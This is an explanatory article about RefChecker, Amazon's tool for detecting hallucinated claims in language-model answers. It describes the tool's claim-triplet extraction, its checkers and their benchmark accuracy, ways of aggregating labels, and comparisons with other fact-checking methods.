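# RefChecker and Amazon's research on detecting hallucinations, with its bearing on the Nova models

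## What RefChecker is and the problem it addresses

RefChecker is an open-source tool for finding unsupported statements in the answers of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, first released it in December 2023, along with a benchmark that measures how often models make such statements. The user supplies an answer and a reference text to compare it with. One model, the extractor, breaks the answer into small factual claims, and a checker compares each claim with the reference and labels it. Amazon also makes its own language models, the Nova family, and includes "veracity and robustness" among its eight dimensions of responsible AI.

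The errors RefChecker is meant to detect can be very small. In *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection*, the paper that describes the tool, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) give the example of an answer saying that the English new wave band A Flock of Seagulls originally performed "I Ran (So Far Away)" in 1983. Hu and colleagues mark only the year as wrong, and the difficulty is to catch that error without rejecting the rest of the sentence.

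### The unit of checking

Suppose first that the checker gives one verdict for the whole answer. If the song is one item in a long reply, the checker can easily miss a single wrong year and pass the reply. If it does catch the error, it fails the whole reply without showing the reader which part to distrust. Hu and colleagues accept whole-answer checking for short replies about a simple fact, but the replies they collected from Meta's Llama 2 averaged 150 tokens (words or pieces of words).

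Checking sentence by sentence narrows the search only slightly here, because the sentence about the song contains several facts and the check rejects them all together. A sentence can also be too small a unit to check, since a false claim can span two of them.

Some earlier methods therefore cut sentences into short phrases, which Hu and colleagues call sub-sentences. Their example yields five: that the song is "I Ran", that somebody originally performed it, that A Flock of Seagulls originally performed it, that A Flock of Seagulls is an English new wave band, and that the band performed the song in 1983. Only one of the five contains the error, but three of them overlap, and the second carries almost no information. There is also no clear definition of where a "short phrase" should end, which makes it hard to write good worked examples for the model that does the cutting.

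RefChecker's unit is the claim-triplet, a single factual claim in the form (subject, predicate, object). Knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, store their contents in the same form. The song sentence gives three triplets, here with the title shortened:

| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| A Flock of Seagulls | is | English new wave band |
| I Ran | originally performed by | A Flock of Seagulls |
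| I Ran | released in | 1983 |

Only the last triplet is wrong, and it contains little besides the mistake. *New tool, dataset help detect hallucinations in large language models*, Amazon Science's announcement of RefChecker, gives the sentence "Richard Mulligan played Mr. Kincaid on The Partridge Family" as a second example. RefChecker splits it into one triplet linking the actor to the role and another linking the role to the programme. If a model names the wrong actor, the first triplet is wrong but the second is still correct.

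The choice of unit also changes the score. If a reference supports everything in the song sentence except the year, four of the five phrases pass and two of the three triplets pass, but the sentence as a whole fails. A figure such as "80% of claims supported" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the evaluator counted as a claim.

Rewriting an answer as triplets can also change its meaning. Here, the triplet gives the date of a release, while the original answer gave the date of a performance. The two dates are probably close for a pop single, but a checker given only the triplet evaluates a slightly different claim from the one in the model's answer.

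### References, labels and hallucinations

Hu and colleagues define hallucinations as claims by a language model that factual knowledge does not support, and they use the reference in place of factual knowledge. The checker labels each claim-triplet Entailment if it follows directly from the reference, Contradiction if it conflicts with the reference, or Neutral if the reference is insufficient to settle it. Fact-checking researchers use much the same scheme, with the labels "support", "refute" and "not enough information". The scheme is also standard in natural-language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text supports or contradicts another.

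Each of the three labels describes how a triplet relates to a reference text. The triplet about 1983 is a Contradiction if the reference is an article that gives a different year for the song, and Neutral if it is an article about the band that doesn't date the song. If the article contains the same wrong year, the triplet is labeled Entailment even though it is false.

Amazon's researchers do not use the word "hallucination" quite consistently. In its announcement, Amazon Science describes hallucinations as assertions that sound plausible but are factually inaccurate, which excludes true statements that the reference fails to mention. The paper's definition, read literally, includes them because the reference does not support them. The tool's demonstration website follows the narrower usage. It displays a cross for "hallucinatory" claims and a question mark for neutral ones, according to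 *RefChecker for Fine-grained Hallucination Detection*, the project's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. The broader definition is more useful for a tool that works from references. Under it, both Contradiction and Neutral claims are hallucinations, but a Contradiction means that the claim or the reference needs correcting, while a Neutral claim needs more evidence.

RefChecker does not detect omissions. When an answer leaves out a fact from the reference, there is no triplet for the checker to label, so a badly incomplete answer can still get a perfect score. The developers acknowledge on PyPI that a missing fact should count as a kind of hallucination in machine translation. They limited the release to question answering, summarization and information extraction, where they do not count missing facts as hallucinations.

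### Zero, noisy and accurate context

Where the reference comes from depends on what the model had in front of it, and Hu and colleagues distinguish three settings.

With zero context, the model receives only a question and answers from memory, so the prompt contains nothing to check the answer against. In principle, the right reference would be the model's training text on the subject, but finding that text is still a research problem. In *REFCHECKER*, the preprint of the same paper, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia paragraphs that annotators had matched to factual questions for their benchmark, reasoning that developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. If a new answer has no reference, the tool can search Google and use the pages it finds.

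Noisy context refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages, for instance from the web or a company's files, and the model answers from them. RefChecker uses these passages as the reference even though some may be irrelevant.

In the accurate-context setting, the user supplies a trustworthy document and asks for something based on it, such as a summary. The document serves as the reference, and the checker works the same way as with noisy context. However, an Entailment label is weaker evidence of truth when the context is noisy, because the passages may come from an unfiltered search.

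Human annotators labelled answers from seven models. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues report an average Contradiction rate of 25% with zero context, 13% with noisy context and 6% with accurate context. They take this as a sign of how much context helps. That is plausible, but each setting also had its own questions and kinds of task, so some of the drop may come from easier material. The models, which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are several generations old, so the rates should not be read as estimates for current models.

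The settings cut across an older distinction between factuality and faithfulness hallucinations, which Hu and colleagues take from a 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world, and a faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the text the model received. A model that copies a wrong date from a document produces only the first kind, and one that silently corrects the date produces only the second. *Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Hong Kong's business school, also distinguishes the two and counts both as hallucination. The Chinese edition, *警惕 AI“信口开河”* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues), has results for 37 Chinese and American models, which on the whole were better at staying faithful to a text than at getting facts right.

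Hu and colleagues say that RefChecker handles both kinds of hallucination, those of faithfulness and those of factuality, but the tool only compares a claim with a text. With noisy or accurate context, that text is the model's own input, so the result directly measures faithfulness. With zero context, the text is a reference used in place of the facts, so the result measures factuality only to the extent that the reference is correct and covers the claim.

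### Earlier methods

Hu and colleagues compare RefChecker with three methods from 2023, all of them designed for answers from memory.

SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, needs no reference. It samples several answers to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original answer for consistency with the others, on the assumption that answers tend to agree on facts the model has learned and differ on details it has made up. Hu and colleagues list it in their comparison table as using three labels, although in their text they describe the labels of earlier work as binary.

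FActScore, by Min and colleagues, requires a reference. A GPT model splits a generated biography into sub-sentences, and a GPT-based checker marks each as factual or not. FacTool, by Chern and colleagues, also uses references and two labels, but the unit it checks varies with the task: sub-sentences for question answering, snippets for computer code, statements for mathematics problems and tuples for scientific reviews.

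Checking without a reference is attractive because for many questions nobody has a trustworthy text at hand. Hu and colleagues object that the extra samples cost money and that the result depends on what the checking model knows and how well calibrated it is. One could add that consistency is a poor way to catch errors that a model repeats. If a model has learned that "I Ran" dates from 1983, it will probably give that year in every sample, whereas a reference with the right year would expose the mistake. But somebody still has to find a good reference, even with RefChecker.

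The case for a third label seems stronger. If the only labels are "factual" and "non-factual", a claim that the reference doesn't address must get one of them, and either would misstate the result of the check. Such claims are likely to be common when a long answer is checked against a short reference.

### Releases, authors and the Shanghai lab

RefChecker version 0.1 is dated 7 December 2023 on PyPI. It used GPT-4 and Claude 2 as both extractors and checkers, with a much smaller NLI model as an additional checker. The preprint followed on 23 May 2024, and Hu and colleagues published the work under its new title in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. By then they had named the benchmark KnowHalBench and dropped Claude 2 from their summary of the tool's extractors and checkers, though they had used it to prepare the claims that the human annotators judged.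 The name RefChecker now also refers to an unrelated tool by Mark Russinovich that verifies bibliographic citations. Badalova and Mayr (2026) test that tool in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

The paper has ten authors. Five of them, Xiangkun Hu, Dongyu Ru, Lin Qiu, Tianhang Zhang and Zheng Zhang, list Amazon AWS AI as their affiliation. Yang Xu and Pengfei Liu were at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Yun Luo and Yue Zhang at Westlake University. Qipeng Guo lists Shanghai AI Lab, with a note that he did the work while at Amazon. The paper lists that lab separately from Amazon, which has its own laboratory in Shanghai.

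Amazon's Shanghai AI lab opened in 2018 and seems to have closed in July 2025. Caixin Global's *Amazon to Shut Down Shanghai AI Lab Amid Strategic Shift* (2025) cites a WeChat post of 22 July by Wang Minjie, an applied scientist at the lab, who wrote that it would be dissolved because of "strategic adjustments between China and the United States." Caixin called it AWS's last overseas AI lab. Three days after the post, AFP's *Amazon shuts down Shanghai AI lab* (2025) cited a source with direct knowledge who confirmed the closure, and reported that the lab's web page had gone offline that week. Amazon acknowledged that it was cutting some AWS jobs but declined to confirm the closure directly.

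Two of RefChecker's authors have documented links to the lab. Zheng Zhang, the paper's last author, was its founding director according to Zhang's own CV, which lists RefChecker among selected works. The news site TechNode also names Zhang as the lab's head, and the University of Hong Kong now lists Zhang as a professor. Lin Qiu's speaker profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes Qiu as an applied scientist at the "Amazon Shanghai AI Lab", although its heading gives the location as Bellevue in the United States. For Hu, Ru and Tianhang Zhang, the paper gives only "Amazon AWS AI", which does not specify a location. This evidence is too limited to call RefChecker a product of the Shanghai lab as a whole. It would also be going too far to blame the closure for any slowdown in RefChecker's development, because the newest item in the project's news list on PyPI dates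 from 22 July 2024, a year before Wang's post.

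## How to check a response with RefChecker

A check with RefChecker takes four steps: choosing the reference, extracting the claim-triplets, labelling them, and aggregating the labels into a result for the whole answer. A single command can run the last three steps, and Python code can call the extractor and the checker separately.

### State of the software

RefChecker installs as `refchecker`. The similarly named `academic-refchecker` on PyPI is the unrelated citation tool. RefChecker's latest release, 0.2.14, fixes an error in calls to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the release as more than a year old. Most of the preceding releases also fixed bugs or adjusted connections to model services. SourcePulse, another index, shows that the code last changed a year ago and that no issues or pull requests were opened in the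 preceding 30 days. Users who find a bug will therefore probably have to fix it themselves. The Apache 2.0 licence allows them to modify the code, including for commercial use.

The neglect of RefChecker matters less because the user chooses the models it runs on. Since version 0.2.0, RefChecker has called LLMs through LiteLLM, a library that reaches many providers through one interface. It uses vLLM to run open models on the user's own hardware. The examples on PyPI use Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but a newer model should work too if LiteLLM supports it. The default for both extractor and checker is still the February 2024 version of Claude 3 Sonnet, so it is better to name a model explicitly.

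LiteLLM also brings a security risk. According to its *incident report* (2026), the company's own release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. Anyone who installed or updated RefChecker around that date should check their LiteLLM version.

### Choosing the reference

For a summary or a RAG answer, the reference is already in the model's prompt. For an answer from memory, the user has to supply a reference or turn on RefChecker's Google search, which needs an API key for Serper, a paid search interface.

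The demonstration website searches with the same text it checks. If an answer dates "I Ran" to 1983, the search may favour pages that make the same mistake. The developers call external search "clearly unprincipled" as a way to detect faulty memorization. It is safer to find passages in a trusted source and enter them as the reference. Hu and colleagues report that users asked for a way to connect their own databases. The command line has no such option, but a user can run the retrieval separately.

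### Extracting the triplets

The extractor receives the question and the answer but not the reference. Hu and colleagues prompt it to extract every claim as a triplet and to ignore whether the answer is factual. Without that instruction, the extractor might replace 1983 with the correct year, and the checker would then approve a claim that isn't in the answer.

The question matters because short answers often make no sense without it. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the question is how many years Andre Weiss was at the "University of Dijon in Paris", and the answer is "11 years". The triplet given is (Andre Weiss at University of Dijon in Paris, duration, 11 years). Dijon is not in Paris, so the triplet repeats the questioner's mistake, and a strict checker could reject the triplet even if the eleven years were right.

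Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare extractors on precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. The model marked each triplet as faithful to the answer or not, to measure precision, and listed the claims the extractor had missed, to measure recall.

| Extractor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.4 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude 2 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 6.9 |
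| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 90.5 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 1.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.7 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 5.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.2 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 1.7 |

To make the fine-tuned extractor, Hu and colleagues had the larger Mixtral model extract triplets from 10,000 answers and trained the small Mistral model on the results. The trained model scored higher than Mixtral and came within three points of GPT-4 in a fifth of the time. GPT-4's lead over Claude 2 is less certain. On 30 samples scored by both GPT-4 Turbo and people, GPT-4 Turbo gave GPT-4 94.2 and Claude 2 93.0, while people gave GPT-4 94.8 and Claude 2 95.7. Thirty samples are too few to settle which extractor is better, but the difference does suggest some caution about using one GPT model to grade another.

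The recall column matters most for finding errors. Even GPT-4 missed about one claim in nine, and the checker doesn't evaluate missed claims, so an answer can pass if its only false statement was never extracted as a triplet. Long answers are at particular risk because the command line limits the extractor's output to 500 tokens, half of what Hu and colleagues allowed, unless the user raises the limit.

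Some content does not fit into triplets. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018, false in 2022, and is now true again. If the extractor reduces a statement about 2022 to this triplet, a reference from 2018 will support it. A good extractor can keep a date by giving it its own triplet, as with the song's release year, but the format doesn't require the extractor to do so.

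Triplets also lose the reasoning that connects claims. Suppose an answer says that a firm lost money because it opened a second factory, while the reference mentions the factory but attributes the loss to a lawsuit. The extractor may well return one triplet for the loss and another for the factory. Both should be labeled Entailment, and the false explanation never reaches the checker. RefChecker can extract sub-sentences instead, which might keep the "because", but their boundaries are vague, which is why its developers chose triplets.

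### Labelling the triplets

The simplest checker is a general LLM with a prompt. It receives the question, the reference and a triplet, and returns "Entailment", "Contradiction" or "Neutral".

If the reference consists of several passages, support from any one of them is enough for Entailment. The checker should return Contradiction only when no passage supports the triplet and at least one conflicts with it. For example, if a search returns four pages that correctly date a song to 1982 and one that dates it to 1983, a triplet with the 1983 date is still labeled Entailment. The rule makes sense for RAG, where most passages don't address any given claim, but it hides disagreement between sources.

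Since version 0.2.1, RefChecker can put several triplets into one prompt, so it doesn't have to resend a long reference for each claim. The prompt Hu and colleagues published takes a single triplet, so their scores may not apply to this faster mode.

NLI models do the same job with far fewer parameters. AlignScore has about 356 million, while Mistral 7B has 7 billion. NLI models take little compute to run but accept only short texts, so RefChecker splits long references into pieces of, say, 200 tokens, checks the triplet against each piece and combines the results. This can fail when the evidence is spread across several pieces. In an example on PyPI, the reference mentions Bob's first son Clark, then Clark's two little sisters, then Bob's youngest son, and the claim is that Bob has three children. The whole text refutes the claim, but if the split falls before the youngest son, the first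 piece seems to support it and the second neither supports nor refutes it.

RepC, short for "representation-based classifier", is the developers' compromise between the two. Mistral 7B is a weak checker when it is only prompted. Hu and colleagues instead feed it the reference and the triplet, take the numbers its layers compute, and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier can be a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that best separates the labels, or a two-layer neural network. They trained it on only 2,000 to 4,000 examples from ANLI, a public collection of NLI problems. Among single layers of Mistral, one near the middle usually worked best, but the versions in the table below combine all layers.

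Hu and colleagues tested the checkers on about 11,000 triplets that people had labelled. Accuracy is the share of a checker's labels that match the human ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Checker | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) | Zero context (F1) | Noisy context (F1) | Accurate context (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
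| RepC, neural network | 81.3 | 60.8 | 72.0 | 47.6 | 62.9 |
| RepC, SVM | 79.0 | 60.1 | 73.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4 | 74.8 | 59.8 | 66.1 | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| AlignScore | 78.9 | 59.5 | 70.3 | 50.4 | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 76.6 | 55.9 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 69.4 | 46.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 35.8 |
| Claude 2 | 52.0 | 36.6 | 42.9 | 25.9 | 40.9 |

The figures in the accuracy column are misleadingly high. With accurate context, the human annotators labelled 87.5% of the claims in an average answer Entailment, so a checker that always returned "Entailment" would score around 87%. The best real checker scored 86.5%. Macro-F1 is more informative, because the checker that always returned "Entailment" would get only about 31. By that measure, four checkers are nearly level on average, and the choice depends on the setting. GPT-4 scores highest with noisy context, where references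 can run to thousands of tokens. RepC does worse there, and Hu and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained on passages of under 100 tokens.

### Checkers that rely on their own memory

Claude 2 scored low mostly because it failed to recognize Neutral triplets. Of the 2,622 triplets that people labelled Neutral, it labelled 226 as Neutral, 566 as Entailment and 1,830 (70%) as Contradiction. With noisy context, it recognized only 9 of 436 Neutral triplets. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the model's own knowledge, which the prompt forbids the checker to use.

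The counts alone don't prove that, since a model might also label a claim contradicted when the reference doesn't mention it. Hu and colleagues ran a second test, in which GPT-4 Turbo removed the evidence from the reference by replacing the triplet's subject or object with "####". With the evidence gone, the right label should be Neutral. The table gives the percentage of triplets each checker labeled Neutral.

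| Setting | Source of the answers | GPT-4 as checker | Claude 2 as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate context | GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 12.6 |
| Accurate context | GPT-4 | 53.2 | 11.1 |
| Zero context | GPT-3.5 | 39.5 | 9.5 |
| Zero context | GPT-4 | 43.0 | 11.0 |
| Noisy context | GPT-3.5 | 34.8 | 19.8 |
| Noisy context | GPT-4 | 28.0 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 did better than Claude 2 throughout, but with noisy context it still gave a definite label to at least about two thirds of the triplets, and most of these labels were Entailment. This is the more dangerous error, because a claim that the checker recognizes as true then passes as if the reference supported it.

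Some of these labels may not come from memory. The masking may have missed a second mention of the same fact, particularly among many retrieved passages, and a reader can sometimes guess the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. But both checkers saw the same kind of masked text, so imperfect masking can hardly explain the gap between them. Newer models may well do better, but Hu and colleagues give no score for Claude 3 Sonnet, the current default. Users could repeat the test with a few dozen masked passages before trusting any new checker.

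### Voting among checkers

If single checkers are unreliable, users can combine several. When Amazon Science launched the tool in 2023, it reported, without giving figures, that a majority vote among the automatic checkers agreed best with human annotators. RefChecker's `major` aggregation option takes the most common label among the triplets of one answer, rather than taking a vote among checkers. The command line accepts one checker per run, so the user has to combine several checkers' results by hand.

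A majority vote is convincing only if the judges make different mistakes. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, an August 2026 post, describes a case in which eight of ten LLM judges rate a passage as relevant. If the eight share training data or a prompt, they may all be making the same error. RefChecker's original panel of three looks vulnerable to this because GPT-4 and Claude 2 both tend to approve claims whose evidence is missing, and together they outvote the third checker, an NLI model.

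The method behind the post comes from Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For items with a given true label, they take the probability of a pattern of votes to be proportional to

exp( Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ )

Here hⱼ measures how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ measures how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If every W is zero, the judges are independent and a weighted vote is the best rule. Otherwise the method discounts agreement between judges that usually agree. It needs no human labels. It estimates the true labels from the votes, uses them to estimate h and W, and repeats.

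Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a larger panel may not help. In one of their constructions, each judge is right more often than wrong, but on some positive items nearly the whole panel is wrong together. Let π be the share of positive items and p the chance that the panel gets a positive item right. As the panel grows, the error rate of a rule that treats the judges as independent tends to π(1 − p), which is 10% when π = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

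The test closest to RefChecker's task used about 1,100 news summaries, roughly half of them with invented factual errors. With six judges, a plain majority vote was right on 60% of the summaries, a weighted vote on 61% and the new method on 68%. With ten judges, Amazon Science reports 81% for the new method, 74% for the weighted vote and 56% for the plain vote, which is little better than guessing.

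None of this refutes the 2023 advice, because neither publication tests RefChecker, and a vote can beat each individual checker while leaving much of the information in the votes unused. The method works with two labels for a whole item, whereas RefChecker gives each triplet one of three labels. The method also needs many training items, and the summary test used 1,000. For a small job, it is more practical to choose checkers of different types, such as GPT-4 with AlignScore and RepC, and to read the triplets on which they disagree.

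A different remedy is to let a minority of judges overrule the rest. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, proposes this "minority veto" after finding that LLM judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. Majority voting helped only marginally. A veto suits judges that approve too much, but with a checker like Claude 2, which reports contradictions far too often, it would reject many sound claims.

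### From labels to a result

By default RefChecker reports the rate of each label. If answer i has Cᵢ triplets and Cᵢʸ of them carry the label y, the rate is

rᵢʸ = Cᵢʸ / Cᵢ

To score a model on N answers, Hu and colleagues average these rates over the answers that have at least one triplet:

rʸ = (sum of rᵢʸ over answers with Cᵢ > 0) / (number of answers with Cᵢ > 0)

Every answer counts equally, whatever its length. If one answer consists of a single false claim and another of ten true ones, the model's hallucination rate is 50%, although only one claim in eleven is false.

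Answers without triplets go into a separate figure:

abstain rate = (number of answers with Cᵢ = 0) / N

Abstentions are mostly refusals, such as a request for more context. A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining every hard question, so the hallucination and abstention rates should be read together. RefChecker also records an abstention when the extractor finds no claims in a normal answer, so a high abstention rate is a reason to look at the answers themselves.

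To judge a single answer as a whole, the user has to decide how much a Neutral claim should count. The following example uses two invented answers with five triplets each, labeled E (Entailment), N (Neutral) or C (Contradiction).

| Aggregation rule | E, E, E, N, C | E, E, E, N, N |
|---|---|---|
| Rates (`soft`, the default) | 60% E, 20% N, 20% C | 60% E, 40% N |
| Hallucination rate (N and C together) | 40% | 40% |
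| `strict` | Contradiction | Neutral |
| `major` | Entailment | Entailment |
| Average, with E = 1, N = 0, C = −1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In both answers, 40% of the claims are hallucinated. A rule that flags an answer for any contradiction catches the first but passes the second, even though two of the second answer's five claims have no support. The `major` rule passes both. For a medical leaflet, a stricter rule that fails an answer for any claim without support would probably be better. Hu and colleagues use such a rule for some of their comparisons.

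Strict rules that fail an answer over a single flagged triplet work less well for long answers, because every extra triplet is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound triplets, each independently, it will fail a flawless answer with five triplets 23% of the time and one with twenty triplets 64% of the time. For long texts, the labels on individual triplets are more useful than the overall verdict.

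To act on those labels, the user needs to find the claims in the text. RefChecker has a localization step that compares the parts of a triplet with stretches of the answer and the reference, then marks the most similar ones. The developers suggest removing the passages behind Neutral triplets and correcting those behind Contradictions. They describe the feature as rudimentary, since it matches text by surface similarity and works poorly when the evidence lies in several places. Someone still has to read the marked passages before changing anything.

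## How accurate RefChecker is

Most of the evidence on RefChecker's accuracy comes from KnowHalBench, the benchmark its developers built alongside it. Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to test their choice of triplets and to compare RefChecker with earlier methods. In a few later papers, other teams, one also at Amazon, ran RefChecker on different data.

### The benchmark and its limits

KnowHalBench has 300 questions, 100 for each context setting. The zero-context questions come from NaturalQuestions, a collection that pairs questions with Wikipedia paragraphs. The noisy-context questions come from MS MARCO, which supplies web passages with each question. The accurate-context tasks, such as summaries, come from a collection by the software company Databricks. Seven models from 2023 or earlier answered every question: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, InstructGPT, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B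 and Alpaca 7B. Claude 2 split the 2,100 answers into about 11,000 triplets, which six specialists in language processing labelled.

Two annotators labelled 23% of the triplets and agreed on 95% of those. That is good agreement, though less impressive than it looks because one label dominates. In the accurate-context setting, two people assigning labels at random in the observed proportions would agree about 77% of the time.

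| Average per answer (%) | Zero context | Noisy context | Accurate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 39.8 | 75.6 | 87.5 |
| Neutral | 35.4 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| Contradiction | 24.8 | 12.6 | 5.8 |
| Answers without triplets | 12.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

If Neutral claims count as hallucinations, the rates are 60%, 24% and 12%. The 60% rate, for the zero-context setting, reflects the references as much as the models, because each reference is a single paragraph and long answers contain many true statements that go beyond it. Of all the zero-context triplets, 55% were Neutral, but the share falls to 35% when every answer has equal weight.

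The questions were also chosen to be harder than average. For each setting, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 examples at random and collected answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, InstructGPT, Alpaca and Falcon. They then used Falcon to judge all four answers and kept the 100 examples with the most suspected hallucinations for the benchmark. The benchmark's hallucination rates are therefore probably higher than these models' rates in ordinary use.

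This selection also affects comparisons between models. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues report that Llama 2 did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in all three settings, and take this as a sign that open models were catching up. But the questions were chosen partly using GPT-3.5 Turbo's suspected errors, and not Llama 2's, which gave Llama 2 an advantage.

KnowHalBench is easier than real use in one respect. Every noisy-context question has at least one passage that contains the answer, so the benchmark does not test what happens when retrieval fails completely.

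The annotators labelled triplets that Claude 2 had extracted from the answers. They discarded triplets that misstated the answer, and nobody labelled the claims that Claude 2 had missed. The human hallucination rates therefore leave out some claims, and the checkers were scored on cleaner triplets than RefChecker would have to work with in practice.

### Triplets against other units

Splitting an answer into small claims helps locate an error, but it may not make the verdict on the whole answer more accurate. To test this, Hu and colleagues divided the 2,100 answers into units of four sizes and had each checker label every unit. They then gave each answer the worst label among its units. The table shows the preprint's macro-F1 scores for the resulting verdicts.

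| Checker | Whole answer | Sentence | Sub-sentence | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| RepC, SVM | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 59.8 |
| RepC, neural network | 44.0 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 57.5 |
| RepC, nearest neighbours | 45.4 | 50.8 | 46.3 | 55.3 |
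| Average | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

Triplets have the highest average, 2.6 points above sentences and 7.7 above whole answers. The published paper leaves out Claude 2, which raises these leads to 4.0 and 9.9 points. Both versions of the paper give a ten-point lead over whole answers, but that figure matches only the results from the published paper's six checkers.

The benefit of checking triplets depends heavily on the checker. AlignScore gains more than eleven points when it moves from whole answers to triplets, while GPT-4 gains three. A strong model may gain less because it can find the claims in a paragraph by itself. GPT-4 does only two points better with triplets than with sentences, a difference that could be chance with 300 underlying questions. Claude 2 does worse with triplets than with sentences, perhaps because it so often mistakes Neutral claims for Contradictions, and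 one such mistake can decide the verdict on a whole answer.

The experiment also favours triplets because the annotators labelled nothing else, so the "correct" verdict on an answer has to come from its triplets. If Claude 2 left a false claim out of the triplets, the human verdict doesn't account for it, and a sentence checker that catches the error is marked wrong.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids this problem by using human labels that other researchers had made for short factual sentences. It compares RefChecker with two other methods on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with references taken from Wikipedia. VeriScore, from 2024, writes claims as full sentences and keeps their dates and conditions. TriQua, the paper's own method, attaches such details to a triplet as separate qualifiers. The table gives the Pearson correlation (multiplied by 100) between each method's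 share of supported claims and the human share, and the average error in percentage points.

| Model running the check | RefChecker: correlation / error | VeriScore: correlation / error | TriQua: correlation / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 89.2 / 8.5 | 87.8 / 9.0 | 89.3 / 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 89.4 / 8.5 | 88.7 / 8.7 | 89.8 / 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 90.1 / 8.8 | 88.4 / 8.8 | 89.2 / 8.5 |
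| GLM-5 | 90.5 / 9.0 | 89.1 / 8.9 | 90.5 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.5 / 10.1 | 88.8 / 8.8 | 90.8 / 7.9 |

With four of the five models, RefChecker correlates slightly better than VeriScore, but with GPT-OSS it does clearly worse. This is the best outside evidence that the triplet format still works with 2026 models, but it gives little reason to prefer triplets to well-written sentences. The evidence also covers only biographies, whose many simple facts suit triplets.

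Liu and colleagues mainly object that triplets lose context. RefChecker splits the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" into three triplets. One gives the population as 64.5 million without conditions, and the other two give the year and the exclusion. If the reference gives only a larger total that includes the overseas departments, the first triplet looks like a Contradiction. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a single wrong detail makes the whole claim fail.

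In *Enoki*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) try to keep both context and precision by adding details one at a time. For "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China", their system first checks whether enoki is a mushroom, then whether it is cultivated in China, and then whether it is cultivated in northern China. If only the last check fails, the error must be "northern", and the system can mark that word in the answer. RefChecker's triplets have no such fixed link to the answer's text.

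Human labels have a similar problem when they cover large units of text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) notes that a single label for a sentence may hide an error in one of its facts. A test set with only sentence labels therefore cannot be used to check whether a triplet checker found the right mistake.

### The comparison with earlier methods

On KnowHalBench, Hu and colleagues compared RefChecker with SelfCheckGPT, FActScore and FacTool. They correlated the share of claims each method rejected in an answer with the share that people had labelled Neutral or Contradiction. In the table, r is the Pearson correlation and ρ is Spearman's, which compares only the order of the answers. The table lists RefChecker's extractor first and its checker second.

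| Method | Zero context (r / ρ) | Noisy context (r / ρ) | Accurate context (r / ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 35.4 / 43.2 | 36.3 / 32.2 | 40.2 / 32.6 |
| FActScore | 42.6 / 45.6 | 33.4 / 29.9 | 27.8 / 27.1 |
| FacTool | 59.8 / 62.6 | 46.4 / 38.7 | 31.4 / 32.8 |
| RefChecker, Claude 2 + GPT-4 | 83.7 / 83.0 | 53.1 / 47.9 | 61.0 / 59.0 |
| RefChecker, GPT-4 + GPT-4 | 84.0 / 82.4 | 64.6 / 57.3 | 58.6 / 55.5 |
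| RefChecker, fine-tuned Mistral + AlignScore | 75.8 / 74.2 | 53.9 / 45.1 | 46.3 / 43.2 |

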